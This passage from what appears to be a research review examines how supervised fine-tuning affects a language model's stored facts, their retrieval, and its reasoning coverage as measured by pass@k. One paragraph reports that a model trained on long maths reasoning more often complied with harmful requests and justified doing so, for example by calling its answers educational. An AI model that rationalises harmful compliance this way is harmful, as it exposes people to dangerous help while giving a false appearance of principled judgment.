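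Gekhman and colleagues call the lost answers hallucinations, meaning wrong answers to questions that the base model could answer. They suggest that training on Unknown facts teaches the model to answer without relying on its existing knowledge. When they replaced the Unknown answers with "I don't know", accuracy on the questions the model attempted was 61.8%, and it did not fall with longer training. But the model attempted only 59% of the questions at the best epoch, so it got about 36% of the whole test right, less than the 43.0% from ordinary fine-tuning. The replacement also removed the new facts from the data, so the experiment cannot show whether the model lost answers because it learned to ignore its existing knowledge or because it learned the new facts.

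Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, redesigned the experiment to separate these explanations. They trained on 8,000 HighlyKnown and 8,000 Unknown facts and held out other HighlyKnown facts for testing. They used accuracy on the trained HighlyKnown facts to check whether the model had learned the task, accuracy on the Unknown facts to measure how well it learned new facts, and accuracy on the held-out facts to measure how well it retained what it already knew.

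In their main model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, held-out accuracy peaked at 93% within two epochs and then fell by about 15 points as the model picked up the new facts. Without new facts in the data, it did not fall. These are the final results under four kinds of training:

| Training | New facts correct | Held-out known facts correct |
|---|---|---|
| Known facts only | None in the data | 95.8% |
| Known and new facts, standard SFT | 94.6% | 78.0% |
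| Known and new facts, attention layers only | 1.0% | 93.1% |
| Known and new facts, self-distillation | 93.4% | 90.8% |

Self-distillation, their main remedy, involves no second model, unlike the distillation discussed elsewhere. They first train for one epoch on known facts and save a copy of the model. Training then continues on all the data with the loss

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{task}} + \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{saved}} \,\|\, \pi_{\text{current}}),$$

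leaving aside a temperature adjustment. The first term is the usual cross-entropy, and the second penalises the model for moving its output probabilities away from those of the saved copy. The model still learned nearly all the new facts, while held-out accuracy ended only about 2 points below its peak. Methods that limit changes to the parameters instead of the outputs left it between 80% and 83%. With Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, standard SFT ended 11 to 12 points below training on known facts only, and self-distillation 2 to 3 points below. *MixSD* (2026) uses a related idea. It shows the model the correct answer in the prompt and builds the training text partly from the model's own wording, so that SFT has less to change.

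If the new facts are unwanted, one option is to train only the attention layers, which move information between tokens, though this remedy is less settled. In an appendix on the two larger models, Kaplan and colleagues report that updating the whole attention block did not prevent forgetting, and that they had to update just one part of it. Their detailed results for the small model show no such difference.

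To find the cause of the forgetting, they taught the small model invented locations in real countries. Some locations had names blended from real ones, such as "Bergadena", while others had random identifiers. The model learned all of them, even when there were a million. With a million name-like locations, accuracy on held-out real locations fell by 39 points, but with random identifiers it never fell by more than 4. A habit of guessing cannot explain the difference, because both kinds of example train the model to answer questions it has no basis for answering. A shortage of storage space cannot explain it either, because the number of facts was the same. The experiment is also strong evidence that SFT can add information, because nothing in pretraining could reveal which country a random identifier belongs to.

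Kaplan and colleagues explain the pattern with a simple model of memory. Each subject $x$ has an internal representation $k_x$, and each answer $y$ has an output direction $u_y$. After a small step on a new subject $x_j$ with answer $a_j$, the score of answer $y$ for an old subject $x_h$ changes by about

$$\eta\,\langle u_y,\; u_{a_j} - \bar u_j\rangle\,\langle k_{x_j}, k_{x_h}\rangle,$$

where $\eta$ is the step size and $\bar u_j$ is the average output direction under the model's current prediction. As in the formula from Ren and Sutherland, the push on the training example reaches another question in proportion to how similar the network's representations of the two are. Learning that Bergadena is in Greece therefore pushes Milan towards Greece as well, while learning the same about a random identifier barely affects Milan.

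A fact is lost when these pushes add up to more than the gap between its correct answer and the next most likely answer. The account therefore predicts that a model forgets facts sooner if it was less confident about them. This held in the small model, where standard SFT lowered accuracy on held-out MaybeKnown facts by about 21 points, compared with 13 for HighlyKnown facts measured from the same starting point. The mathematics is too simplified to predict the size of these losses.

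Ordinary instruction data caused a much smaller loss. After SFT on 15,000 examples from Alpaca, a general instruction dataset, the small model scored 2.6 points below the base model on held-out known facts, and with self-distillation it scored 3.1 points above. So when new facts make up only a small part of the data, the loss is probably smaller than in the controlled experiments.

### Why partly known facts make good examples

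If fine-tuning on facts only taught a model how to answer in the right format, HighlyKnown examples should work as well as any. Gekhman and colleagues tested this by training on one category at a time. The table gives accuracy on held-out questions at the best epoch, with the overall score after 50 epochs in the last column:

| Training examples | HighlyKnown | MaybeKnown | WeaklyKnown | Unknown | All | All, 50 epochs |
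|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | 98.7% | 60.1% | 9.0% | 0.6% | 40.5% | 40.0% |
| MaybeKnown | 98.4% | 69.9% | 12.1% | 1.0% | 43.6% | 43.2% |
| WeaklyKnown | 95.0% | 59.2% | 8.6% | 0.4% | 39.2% | 35.4% |
| Unknown | 95.6% | 52.9% | 6.5% | 0.6% | 37.5% | 25.8% |

Training on MaybeKnown examples gave the best overall result, mainly because accuracy on other MaybeKnown questions was almost 10 points higher than after training on HighlyKnown examples. This may be because the gradient on an answer's logit is proportional to $1-p$, where $p$ is the probability the model already assigns to that answer. MaybeKnown examples therefore produce larger updates than HighlyKnown ones, and these updates strengthen an existing association instead of creating a new one.

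The gain comes almost entirely from sharpening the probabilities the model already had. Judging by the number of test questions in each category, fewer than 1% of the questions that the model trained on MaybeKnown facts answered correctly were Unknown. But the sharpening involves more than learning a format, since all four datasets taught the same one.

Sharpening a model on facts it is sure of can also make it answer correctly less often on facts it is less sure of. When Kaplan and colleagues trained only on HighlyKnown facts, accuracy on held-out WeaklyKnown facts fell from about 16% to below 5%. Training on a mixture of HighlyKnown and Unknown facts left accuracy on those facts at about 14%.

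Ye, Yang and colleagues (2025) also varied the amount of data in *Analyzing the Effects of Supervised Fine-Tuning on Model Knowledge*. They asked five Llama base models to complete each fact in 21 wordings, with ten samples per wording, and sorted the facts into five groups by the share of correct completions. They then trained for one epoch on data from one group at a time.

With the Llama 3 models, they found that accuracy peaked at only 240 examples and then declined. The decline depended heavily on the group, however. In the Llama-3-8B runs that they later used to test undoing the updates, going from 240 to 1,920 examples changed average accuracy as follows:

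| Base model's success rate on the training facts | 240 examples | 1,920 examples |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 55.3% | 45.0% |
| Above 0%, up to 25% | 58.0% | 52.4% |
| 25–50% | 59.3% | 58.8% |
| 50–75% | 59.1% | 57.7% |
| 75–100% | 54.0% | 55.2% |

More data did serious harm only when the model rarely or never knew the facts. The best results came with 240 examples, but the Llama 2 models peaked at other amounts of data.

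These averages give all five groups equal weight, although the best-known facts make up less than a tenth of the test. Weighting the main 1,920-example results by each group's actual size gives about 44% correct after training on facts from the 25–50% group and 31% after training on facts the model never got right. Facts from the group just above zero then come second, with 42%. Partly known examples are still the best choice under either weighting.

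In the same runs, Llama-3-8B trained for a single pass on 1,920 facts that it had never completed correctly. It then got 16.6% of them right, compared with about 1.8% of held-out facts from the same group. Most of this difference of about 15 points is new knowledge.

### Undoing part of the update

Ye and colleagues then asked how much of the change to the network was useful. They ranked each parameter by its relative change, $|s-p|/|p|$, where $p$ and $s$ are its values before and after fine-tuning. They reset the parameters that had changed most to their original values and tested the model again without further training.

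Resetting 20% of the parameters improved every Llama-3-8B model trained on 1,920 examples. For the model trained on facts it had never got right, average accuracy rose from 45.0% to 54.8%, while accuracy on the training facts fell only from 16.6% to 15.2%. The reset therefore recovered much of the lost knowledge and kept most of the new, which agrees with the self-distillation result that a model can learn new facts without losing so many old ones. For the model trained on the 25–50% group, average accuracy rose from 58.8% to 62.2%, and accuracy on the training facts also rose.

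Only some of the parameters can be reset without badly hurting performance. Resetting 40% reduced two of the five models to 22% and 7%, and resetting 60% left all five below 2%.

Ye and colleagues conclude that up to 90% of the parameter updates do not improve knowledge. That figure is a share of the sum of the relative changes, which gives great weight to parameters close to zero. A change from 0.0001 to 0.0002 counts as 1, while a change from 0.1 to 0.11 counts as only 0.1, although it is 100 times larger in absolute terms. The experiment therefore shows that many changes to small parameters are unnecessary or harmful, but not that a model could do without 90% of what SFT taught it.

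### Training examples that stay unlearned

In the experiment by Gekhman and colleagues, the model eventually learned every example, but it trained for 50 epochs on short factual answers. Ordinary fine-tuning is shorter and uses more varied data. In *Why Supervised Fine-Tuning Fails to Learn*, Xue, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested models on the examples they had been trained on, after the loss had stopped falling, and found that the models had failed to learn an average of 15.3% of them across ten datasets.

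To compare different kinds of data, the researchers turned each example into a multiple-choice question and ran the model on it five times. An example counted as unlearned if fewer than 20% of the runs were correct, which means none of the five. With four options, a model that guesses at random would get at least one run right about 76% of the time, so the test misses many examples that the model does not know. It may also count as unlearned some examples that the model could reproduce in their original wording but not recognise in a list of options.

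Xue and colleagues attribute the failures to five causes:

| Cause | Share of unlearned examples |
|---|---|
| The base model lacks the knowledge | 18.7% |
| The example conflicts with what the base model learned | 13.2% |
| Examples in the dataset contradict one another | 14.1% |
| Later training overwrites earlier examples | 17.4% |
| Training is too short for rare or complex examples | 14.6% |

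The shares add up to 78%, which leaves more than a fifth of the failures unexplained. The test for missing knowledge is also generous, since it requires only that the base model's accuracy on a question is not above 80%. A question that the base model answers correctly 70% of the time could count as missing knowledge, even though SFT would only need to sharpen the answer. Still, less than a fifth of the failures meet this test.

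To find confident errors, Xue and colleagues gave the base model the multiple-choice questions and flagged those where it chose a wrong option with a probability above a set threshold. Such errors tend to persist through fine-tuning, even though the loss penalizes them heavily. The probability of a very confident wrong answer has to fall a long way, and training on related examples may raise it again because they share the same parameters. A similar conflict can arise on a single token of a long solution, which matters for the altered losses discussed later.

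Their remedy for both missing knowledge and confident errors is continued pretraining, which trains the base model on more ordinary text before SFT. For missing knowledge, they collected about 20 documents on each unfamiliar subject, excluding the training examples, and mixed one part of this text with four parts general text. On the medical dataset MedQA, this raised the share of knowledge gaps that the model filled from 65.3% to 82.1%, while extending SFT from two epochs to ten raised it only to 66.8%. Results on legal, technical and financial data were similar. The comparison does not prove that SFT cannot teach these facts, because the longer SFT runs repeated the same examples while continued pretraining supplied new documents.

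Confident errors were harder to repair. Continued pretraining lowered Qwen-7B's conflict rate on the medical dataset MedMCQA from 14.5% to 10.7%. Across all models and datasets, it removed only about a quarter of the conflicts and raised accuracy by 1.6 to 2.8 points. But when Xue and colleagues applied it to another model, OLMo2-7B, performance fell on all six general benchmarks, by 1.2% to 8.1%. They suggest that the model was adjusting to the new material, but the decline may reflect the same interference between new and old facts that Kaplan and colleagues observed.

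### Using a stored fact in other wordings

A model can reproduce a fact in the wording it trained on and still fail when the wording changes. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It*, showed this with invented countries and their capitals. They first trained two copies of a small language model, Pythia-410M, on the same facts, using five forms for one copy, including questions and short dialogues, and only statements for the other. Both copies then learned 1,000 new facts, all as statements of the form "The capital of X is Y."

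| Request | Earlier training on statements only | Earlier training on five forms |
|---|---|---|
| "The capital of X is" | 99.5% | 99.7% |
| "The capital of X:" | 2.4% | 99.3% |
| "- Capital of X:" | 0.0% | 97.7% |
| "X's capital is" | 3.9% | 16.5% |

None of the last three forms appeared in either stage. Training the statements-only model four times as long on the new facts left its score on the list form at zero. But the network did contain the facts. When Jang and colleagues replaced the model's internal state just before the answer to a list request with the state from the matching statement, accuracy rose from zero to 96.3%. Rewriting the list request to end in "is" worked almost as well.

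The earlier training helped even when its facts were wrong. After a first stage that paired countries with other countries' capitals, the model answered 68% of requests in the second and third forms correctly, compared with 1% after training on statements alone. So the model learned to respond to a kind of request separately from the facts. This fits part of the superficial alignment hypothesis, but the capitals still had to come from the training data. The main results are from a very small model, although similar differences appeared in models of up to about 1.5 billion parameters. The five-form results suggest that a model already trained on many kinds of question should have less trouble.

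The failure also occurs when the question reverses a statement. In *The Reversal Curse* (2023), a small version of GPT-3 that had learned to give names from descriptions was right 99.9% of the time, but it was never right when asked to give descriptions from names. When the statement was in the prompt, the same model reversed it 97% of the time. *Rote Learning Considered Useful* (2025) reports 1% accuracy on reversed questions after plain SFT and 100% with the facts in the prompt.

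### Using a stored fact in reasoning

Combining facts is harder still. In *Towards Mechanistically Understanding Why Memorized Knowledge Fails to Generalize*, Dai, Rao and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned six models on biomedical and academic facts. The models could recall at most about 6% of these facts before fine-tuning and 97% to nearly 100% afterward. But they correctly answered only 5% to 18% of questions that required chaining two of the facts, such as finding the drug that targets a protein identified by another fact.

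They did much better, at 77% to 98%, on questions that asked what two subjects had in common. But the model had often already memorised the answer for each subject separately, so these questions are weaker evidence of reasoning.

Some of the difficulty with chaining is not specific to SFT, since facts from pretraining are evidently also harder to combine from memory than from text. *ImplicitHop* (2026) tested three much larger models, DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron, on facts they already knew, with written reasoning turned off. The models combined two facts correctly in 37% to 64% of cases from memory, and in at least 94% when the facts were in the prompt. The models and questions differ too much from those of Dai and colleagues for a direct comparison.

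Dai and colleagues tested whether the fine-tuned facts were missing from the model or present but inaccessible. They copied the internal representation of a question's subject from one layer of the network into another. This added no outside information, but it raised accuracy on chained questions to between 18% and 54%. These figures are upper limits because they come from the most effective choice of layers. They still suggest that many of the facts were present in a part of the network where later steps of the computation could not use them.

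Dai and colleagues turned this into a training method that makes a middle layer's representation of the subject resemble that of a deeper layer. It improved chaining in all four models they tested and nearly doubled accuracy in Qwen2.5. A simpler approach is to change the data. *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (2025) had the model reason about facts in its prompt to produce additional training examples. Fine-tuning on the enlarged dataset improved results on both reversed statements and syllogisms, in which the model draws a conclusion from two premises. SFT then no longer has to generalize from a fact by itself, because the training data already include some of the conclusions that follow from it.

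## Sampling many answers before and after fine-tuning on reasoning

A model can work out the answer to a maths problem without having stored it. Researchers therefore cannot sort reasoning problems into known and unknown as neatly as facts, so they instead sample many solutions to each problem before and after training and compare pass@k, the share of problems with at least one correct answer in $k$ samples. If training only sharpens existing probabilities, the base model's pass@k should approach the fine-tuned model's as $k$ grows, because the base model already gives the same correct answers less often. A gap that persists at the largest practical $k$ suggests that training made some very rare answers much more common.

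### Why distillation looked different from reinforcement learning

As noted earlier, Yue and colleagues found that base models overtake their RLVR-trained versions at large $k$. On the Minerva problems, for example, a 32-billion-parameter base model led its RLVR-trained version by about 9 points at $k = 128$. The pattern also held for programming, where lucky guesses are rare. On two AIME 2024 problems, the base model assigned the RLVR-trained model's solutions about the same per-token probability as its own more typical solutions.

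Yue and colleagues then ran the same comparison on a distilled model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. The company DeepSeek made it by fine-tuning the base model Qwen2.5-Math-7B on long solutions written by its much stronger reasoning model, R1. The distilled model scored well above the base model at every $k$. They concluded that distillation, unlike RLVR, can give a model reasoning patterns it did not have.

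This appeared to show that SFT adds ability, because RLVR served as a control. An RLVR-trained version of the same base model was far ahead of the base model at small $k$ but lost its lead at large $k$, so the test could evidently detect sharpening. The result also fit how the two methods work, since only SFT can reinforce solutions that the model never samples. But the comparison could not show which part of the teacher's data made the difference.

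The RLVR half of the comparison now looks less secure. Yang (2026) points out in *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real—and Why* that estimates of pass@k at neighbouring values of $k$ reuse the same samples, so separate error bars at each $k$ cannot establish that two curves cross. Yang accepts a crossing only if the trained model is ahead at some small $k$ and behind at a larger one, with 95% confidence for the whole curve at once. Yang applied this test to nine public RLVR models, including four that Yue and colleagues had relied on, at the usual limits of 3,000 to 16,000 tokens per response. Only one passed, narrowly, and none did after a correction for testing several models.

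Token limits can also create or hide a crossing, because a response that runs out of tokens before reaching an answer counts as wrong. At a limit of 8,000 tokens, a small model distilled from R1 ran out in 31% of its responses, while a version with further RLVR training ran out in 12%. Their curves did not cross at that limit. They crossed at 16,000 tokens, but the crossing was statistically supported only at 32,000. Yue and colleagues allowed about 16,000 tokens. If that limit affected their results, it probably reduced the distilled model's measured lead over its base model, because distilled models write long solutions.

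Yang also ran a more controlled comparison, which supports the original contrast. Yang trained four versions of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B with variants of GRPO and another with SFT, then measured pass@k up to $k = 4{,}096$ on 3,000 new problems. All four GRPO versions fell behind the base model at around $k = 200$ and stayed behind, while the SFT version stayed significantly ahead throughout. This evidence is stronger than the original curve because it covers many more problems and a much larger $k$. If a base model fails a problem in all 4,096 attempts, its success rate on that problem is below about 0.07% with 95% confidence.

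The contrast is still not absolute. In the models that Yang examined most closely, RLVR improved accuracy on hard problems on average, and the losses at large $k$ came from 2% to 3% of the problems that the starting model had solved. On those problems, the trained model settled on a single wrong answer. One starting model solved each of two AIME 2024 problems in 14 of 128 attempts. After RLVR, it solved one of them 105 times and the other not at all. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) reports that RLVR can raise pass@128 above the base model's, but only if pretraining covered the task only lightly and the RLVR problems are at the edge of what the model can do.

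Matsutani, Takashiro and colleagues (2025), in *RL Squeezes, SFT Expands*, drew 256 responses per competition problem, separated correct from incorrect ones, and grouped those with similar text. Models distilled from R1 produced more distinct groups of correct solutions than their base models and kept the variety of incorrect ones. RLVR reduced the number of both correct and incorrect groups. They infer that SFT teaches new solution strategies. However, they measured similarity by the overlap between short strings of characters, so two write-ups of the same method can end up in different groups. The result is good evidence that SFT makes solutions more varied in wording, but weaker evidence that it teaches new methods.

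### Does the gain come from new knowledge?

Kim and colleagues accept that the distilled model has better coverage but question why. A teacher's solutions contain both a way of reasoning and knowledge of the subject. DeepSeek reportedly used about 800,000 of them, which may well have included mathematics that the base model lacked. To separate the two, Kim and colleagues compared three models:

- The base model was Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B.
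- The DeepSeek model was DeepSeek's distilled version of that base model.
- The reasoning-only model was one they trained themselves, to pass on a teacher's way of reasoning without new knowledge.

To train the reasoning-only model, the researchers first had the base model make 256 attempts at each of the 7,500 training questions in MATH, a set of competition math problems. They discarded every question it never got right. A stronger reasoning model, QwQ-32B, then wrote eight solutions to each remaining question, and the researchers fine-tuned the base model on up to four correct ones per question. The distillation worked by the usual measure, raising accuracy on the 500 test questions of MATH500 from 60% to 68%.

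On AIME 2025, the DeepSeek model had higher coverage than the base model, with a pass@256 of 70.0% compared with 56.7%. The base model was still at 56.7% after 512 samples. The reasoning-only model beat the base model at small $k$, but the base model caught up and even overtook it as $k$ grew. The same happened on the hardest MATH500 questions and with a different base model, Qwen2.5-3B.

Kim and colleagues also grouped the MATH500 questions by how often the base model had solved them:

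| Base model's correct answers out of 256 | What happened after training | DeepSeek model | Reasoning-only model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 4 | Fell to zero | 2 of 18 questions | 7 of 18 questions |
| 5 to 16 | Fell to a lower group | 0 of 34 questions | 10 of 34 questions |

The DeepSeek model improved at every level of difficulty, including on questions the base model had never solved. The reasoning-only model improved mainly on questions the base model already solved fairly often, much like a model after RLVR. Kim and colleagues conclude that distillation raises coverage only when it brings new knowledge, and that teaching reasoning patterns alone raises accuracy but makes the model worse on some of the hardest questions.

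This conclusion rests partly on small numbers. AIME 2025 has 30 questions, so the gap between 70.0% and 56.7% is four questions. Luck could also explain part of the fall to zero. If a question's true success rate is 1 in 256, another 256 samples from the same model would contain no correct answer 37% of the time, compared with about 2% of the time if the rate is 4 in 256. Without any training, two or three of the 18 questions would be expected to fall to zero if they were spread evenly over one to four correct answers, and six or seven if the base model had solved each of them only once. The 10 of 34 questions that dropped out of the next group are harder to explain by luck.

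The larger problem is that the two distilled models differ in many ways besides whether their data contained new knowledge. The reasoning-only model was trained on fewer than 30,000 solutions, and the DeepSeek model on about 800,000. The reasoning-only model also had a different teacher, and its training questions were fairly easy for the base model, which solved 97% of the MATH training questions at least once in 256 tries but only 57% of the AIME 2025 questions. Any of these differences could affect coverage. For instance, Hou and colleagues found that SFT on more solutions to the same problems improved general reasoning.

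The filter also removed only about 200 of the 7,500 training questions, because the base model failed every attempt on only about 3% of them. It kept questions that the base model had solved once in 256 attempts, and a reliable method for solving such a question is, for practical purposes, new to the model. A cleaner test would train one model on 30,000 solutions to hard questions and another on 800,000 solutions to questions the base model often solves.

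Coverage can also rise without new facts, according to a controlled experiment in *On-Policy Distillation Teaches New Skills but Not New Knowledge* (Tang and Yang, 2026). The "facts" are random tables that turn two digits into a third, so a model can learn them only by memorising them. A starting model learned 20 tables and how to apply them in a chain, using each result in the next step. It almost never solved branching problems, which require computing two results separately and then combining them.

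Tang and Yang then trained a copy of this model further on data that included branching problems, using only the same 20 tables. With Qwen3-4B, the success rate rose from almost zero to 100% on new problems whose branching structure had not appeared in the copy's training. The copy had learned to combine facts it already had.

They used such copies as teachers in on-policy distillation, in which the student writes its own solutions and learns to match the teacher's probabilities for each token. Averaged over four models, students reached 79% on unseen structures with one try and 88% with 32 tries. When the teacher had no extra skill, students scored below 1% with one try. This kind of distillation passed on few new facts, and students got only 13% of lookups in new tables right. Much of that weakness came from the direction of the KL divergence in the loss, and switching to the direction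 SFT uses restored much of the transfer of facts.

These problems are artificial, and Tang and Yang deliberately trained the starting model on chains alone. But the results show that coverage can rise without "new knowledge" in the sense of new facts. Kim and colleagues could reply that a new way of combining facts is itself knowledge, but their conclusion would then mean little more than that coverage rises when the data supply something the model lacked.

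A different explanation is that a long response can contain several attempts, while pass@k counts it as one. *ReJump* (2025) found that distilled models had a lower success rate per attempted solution than their base models, but a higher pass@1, because each response tried more solutions and more varied ones. If a distilled model makes four attempts per response, then 256 of its responses contain as many attempts as 1,024 responses with one attempt each. This probably does not account for the whole gap on AIME 2025, because doubling the base model's samples from 256 to 512 did not raise its score. But some of the apparent improvement in mathematics may come from making more attempts per response.

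### Expert solutions in the model's own words

An expert's solution can be improbable under the base model because of its method or its wording, and SFT trains the model on both the method and the wording. In *Finetuning with Sampling*, Karan, Chen and Du (2026) try to remove the unfamiliar wording while keeping the content. They aim for the ideal distribution described earlier, which deletes the base model's wrong answers and rescales the rest, but they keep the answers that carry the same information as the expert's solution. If the model almost never succeeds by itself, sampling until it does would take far too long, so they begin with the expert's solution in the prompt.

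The method, which they call projection sampling, works as follows. The model sees the question, the expert solution and a partial draft, and continues the draft in its own words. The program then cuts the draft at a random point, has the model write a new continuation, and decides whether to keep the new version $x'$ or the old one $x$. In theory, it accepts the new version with probability

$$A(x', x) = \min\left\{1,\; \frac{p(x')\,\kappa(x \mid x')}{p(x)\,\kappa(x' \mid x)}\right\},$$

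where $p$ is the probability the model gives to a text without seeing the expert solution, and $\kappa$ is the probability of proposing one version from the other with the solution in view. In practice, to save computation, Karan and colleagues keep whichever version has the higher $p$. They build up each solution block by block, with ten such steps per block, and then run ordinary SFT on the results. Depending on the task and the model, about 94% to 96% of the rewritten solutions kept the right answer.

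They compared the method with several others, including on-policy self-distillation, in which the model learns to match the probabilities it would give if it could see the expert solution. The chemistry and medicine tests started from the instruction-tuned model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and the maths test from the base model Qwen2.5-3B. Accuracy is for a single try:

| Training | Chemistry | Maths | Medicine |
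|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.3% | 31.5% | 35.3% |
| SFT on the expert solutions | 61.8% | 24.3% | 44.8% |
| SFT on a single rewrite | 61.3% | Not reported | 45.7% |
| On-policy self-distillation | 61.8% | 26.7% | 46.6% |
| RLVR (GRPO) | Not reported | 45.7% | Not reported |
| SFT with projection sampling | 66.0% | 49.5% | 45.8% |

Projection sampling helped most in maths, where SFT on the original solutions had made the model worse. In chemistry it scored about 4 points higher than ordinary SFT, and in medicine it was no better than a single rewrite. Projection sampling also reduced forgetting. After chemistry training, average accuracy on five other tests fell by 7.7 points with ordinary SFT and by 1.1 with projection sampling. After medical training, it fell by 24.4 points with ordinary SFT and by 8.1 with projection sampling.

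The rewritten solutions have to suit the model being fine-tuned. When Karan and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen on chemistry solutions rewritten for another model, Olmo, its accuracy was 57.3%, lower than after ordinary SFT on the expert solutions. Those rewrites were about as accurate as Qwen's own rewrites, so Qwen probably did worse because the text was less natural for it.

The maths gain is hard to interpret as new ability, because GRPO achieved most of it without expert solutions. The baseline also looks unusually low. Karan and colleagues report that the untrained Qwen2.5-3B scored 24.5% on MATH500, and 58.2% after projection sampling. Kim and colleagues measured 54.9% for the same base model and test, using a prompt that contained only the question. Much of the 34-point gain may therefore come from the model answering reliably under a prompt that the base model handled badly.

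The chemistry experiment tests coverage directly, though it starts from Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, which is instruction-tuned rather than a base model. With one try, projection sampling raised accuracy from 32.8% to 58.3%, slightly less than the 59.7% from on-policy self-distillation. Above $k = 2$, it was ahead of self-distillation, and it stayed ahead of the starting model up to the largest $k$. On some questions that the starting model never answered correctly, the success rate rose to as high as 67.2%. That rate and the next one reported, 53.1%, correspond to 43 and 34 correct answers out of 64, so Karan and colleagues probably drew 64 samples per question or a multiple of that. If they drew 64, zero correct answers puts the original success rate below about 4.6%, and a rise from there to 67% is far too large to be luck.

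These correct answers are new relative to the starting model, but the original base model might have produced some of them. Olmo's earlier fine-tuning could have made them rarer, and the chemistry training would then have restored them. Some of the test questions are multiple choice, and a model that guessed evenly among four options would almost certainly be right at least once in 64 tries. If the starting model was never right on such a question, it probably strongly favored a wrong option, and SFT corrected that error. The comparison also has no pass@k curve for SFT on the original expert solutions, so it is unclear whether the new answers depended on the rewriting.

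Training data chosen to resemble the model's own writing can still teach it something new, because the expert solution in the prompt supplies what the model lacks. The rewriting removes only unnecessary differences from that writing, so the model still has to learn how to reach the right answer, but not someone else's style.

### Training length, data quality and the strength of the base model

Other studies report that SFT on reasoning improves the trained subject and little else. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (Ren, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reproduced this result but found that it depended on the conditions. The base model Qwen3-14B was fine-tuned on about 20,000 maths problems with long, verified solutions from a larger model. After one pass through the data, the model was substantially better at maths, but it had improved only slightly in programming and science and followed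 instructions less well. With eight passes, scores on several of the non-maths tests first fell and then recovered to well above the base model's level. Responses were often longest when scores were lowest and became shorter as scores recovered, so the model seems to have copied the length of the solutions before learning to use them.

Repeating examples helped more than adding new ones. With the number of training steps and the batch size fixed, eight passes over 2,500 examples gave 61.7% on AIME 2024, while one pass over 20,000 gave 48.0%. A study that stops after one pass can therefore underestimate how much a model would learn from the same data. But much longer training at a high, constant learning rate eventually hurt performance, even in maths.

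The content of the solutions mattered at least as much. These are the results for Qwen3-14B after eight passes over different datasets of the same size:

| Training data | AIME 2024 | Programming (LiveCodeBench) | Science (GPQA-Diamond) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.7% | 37.5% | 44.1% |
| Maths with long reasoning | 66.0% | 55.1% | 63.3% |
| The same solutions, long reasoning removed | 17.0% | 40.3% | 48.3% |
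| Short human solutions of mixed quality | 14.0% | 20.4% | 38.4% |
| Long reasoning about an arithmetic game | 41.7% | 43.8% | 53.0% |

In the arithmetic game Countdown, the player combines given numbers with the four basic operations to reach a target number. Solutions involve a lot of trial, error and checking but hardly any mathematical knowledge. Yet training on them nearly tripled the model's score on AIME 2024, so most of the knowledge needed for those extra answers must have been in the base model already. The training apparently taught the model a way of searching that made this knowledge usable. The same data raised the AIME score of InternLM2.5-20B, a larger model that is weaker at reasoning, only from 1.7% to 2.3%.

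The habit of persistent searching also carried over to harmful requests, which models complied with more often after training on long maths solutions. Qwen3-14B used its reasoning to justify complying in 67% of its responses to such requests, for example by calling the answer educational. The figure was 31% after training on the same solutions without the long reasoning, and 6% for the base model. Since both training sets contained the same maths, the difference between them must come largely from the style of reasoning.

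Ren and colleagues also trained smaller versions of Qwen3 on the long maths solutions. The smaller models gained less, and the 1.7-billion-parameter model improved little or got worse on every test, even in maths. This is another reason to be cautious about Kim and colleagues' conclusion, since their students had only 1.5 and 3 billion parameters. A larger student might have gained coverage from the same reasoning-only data. The results for the larger models don't establish this, because Ren and colleagues report average accuracy, not pass@k. A rise from 14.7% to 41.7% could come entirely from problems that the base model already solved occasionally.

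### Which problems become solvable

Sun, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Climbing the Ladder of Reasoning*, looked at the 30 problems of AIME 2024 by level of difficulty. They started from an instruction-tuned model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, and fine-tuned it on different numbers of solutions written by R1. Each figure is based on eight attempts per problem:

| Model | Easy (4) | Medium (10) | Hard (12) | Extremely hard (4) | Average accuracy | Solved at least once |
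|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 71.9% | 13.8% | 1.0% | 0% | 14.6% | 33.3% |
| 100 solutions | 40.6% | 8.8% | 0% | 0% | 8.3% | 23.3% |
| 500 solutions | 96.9% | 82.5% | 11.5% | 0% | 45.0% | 63.3% |
| 2,000 solutions | 100% | 92.5% | 38.5% | 0% | 59.6% | 83.0% |
| 10,000 solutions | 100% | 97.5% | 52.1% | 0% | 66.7% | 83.0% |
| R1, the teacher | 100% | 98.8% | 78.1% | 9.4% | 78.8% | 90.0% |

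After fine-tuning on 500 to 1,000 examples, the model went from failing most medium problems to almost always solving them. The subject of the examples hardly mattered. When Sun and colleagues used 1,000 long solutions from a single branch of mathematics, such as algebra or geometry, accuracy on medium problems was between 87% and 93% for every branch they chose. Shorter solutions, or solutions in a different teacher's style, worked less well. As with the arithmetic game, this suggests that the model already had the mathematical knowledge and learned to work through problems at greater length.

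These results do not show that the correct answers to the medium problems were new to the model. The starting model failed all eight attempts at half of the medium problems, but eight failures are consistent with a success rate as high as about 31%. Sun and colleagues also defined the levels by the models' results. A problem counted as medium if models fine-tuned on small datasets solved it more than half the time, so the sudden jump at that level partly results from the definition.

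Accuracy on hard problems rose more gradually, roughly with the logarithm of the number of examples, and levelled off at about 65% even for a public model trained on a million solutions. Sun and colleagues attribute the failures mainly to long chains of steps that each have to succeed. They split one geometry problem into four parts, and a model fine-tuned on 1,000 solutions scored 100%, 100%, 87.5% and 37.5% on them. Multiplying these scores gives 33%, close to the model's 37.5% on the whole problem. Wang and colleagues found the same pattern in their artificial algebra problems.

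In the table, going from 100 to 2,000 solutions raised both average accuracy and the share of problems solved at least once. Between 2,000 and 10,000, accuracy rose another 7 points, but the share solved at least once stayed at 83%. The extra data therefore seems to have made the model more consistent on problems it could already solve, although 30 problems and eight attempts are too few to rule out a small increase in that share.

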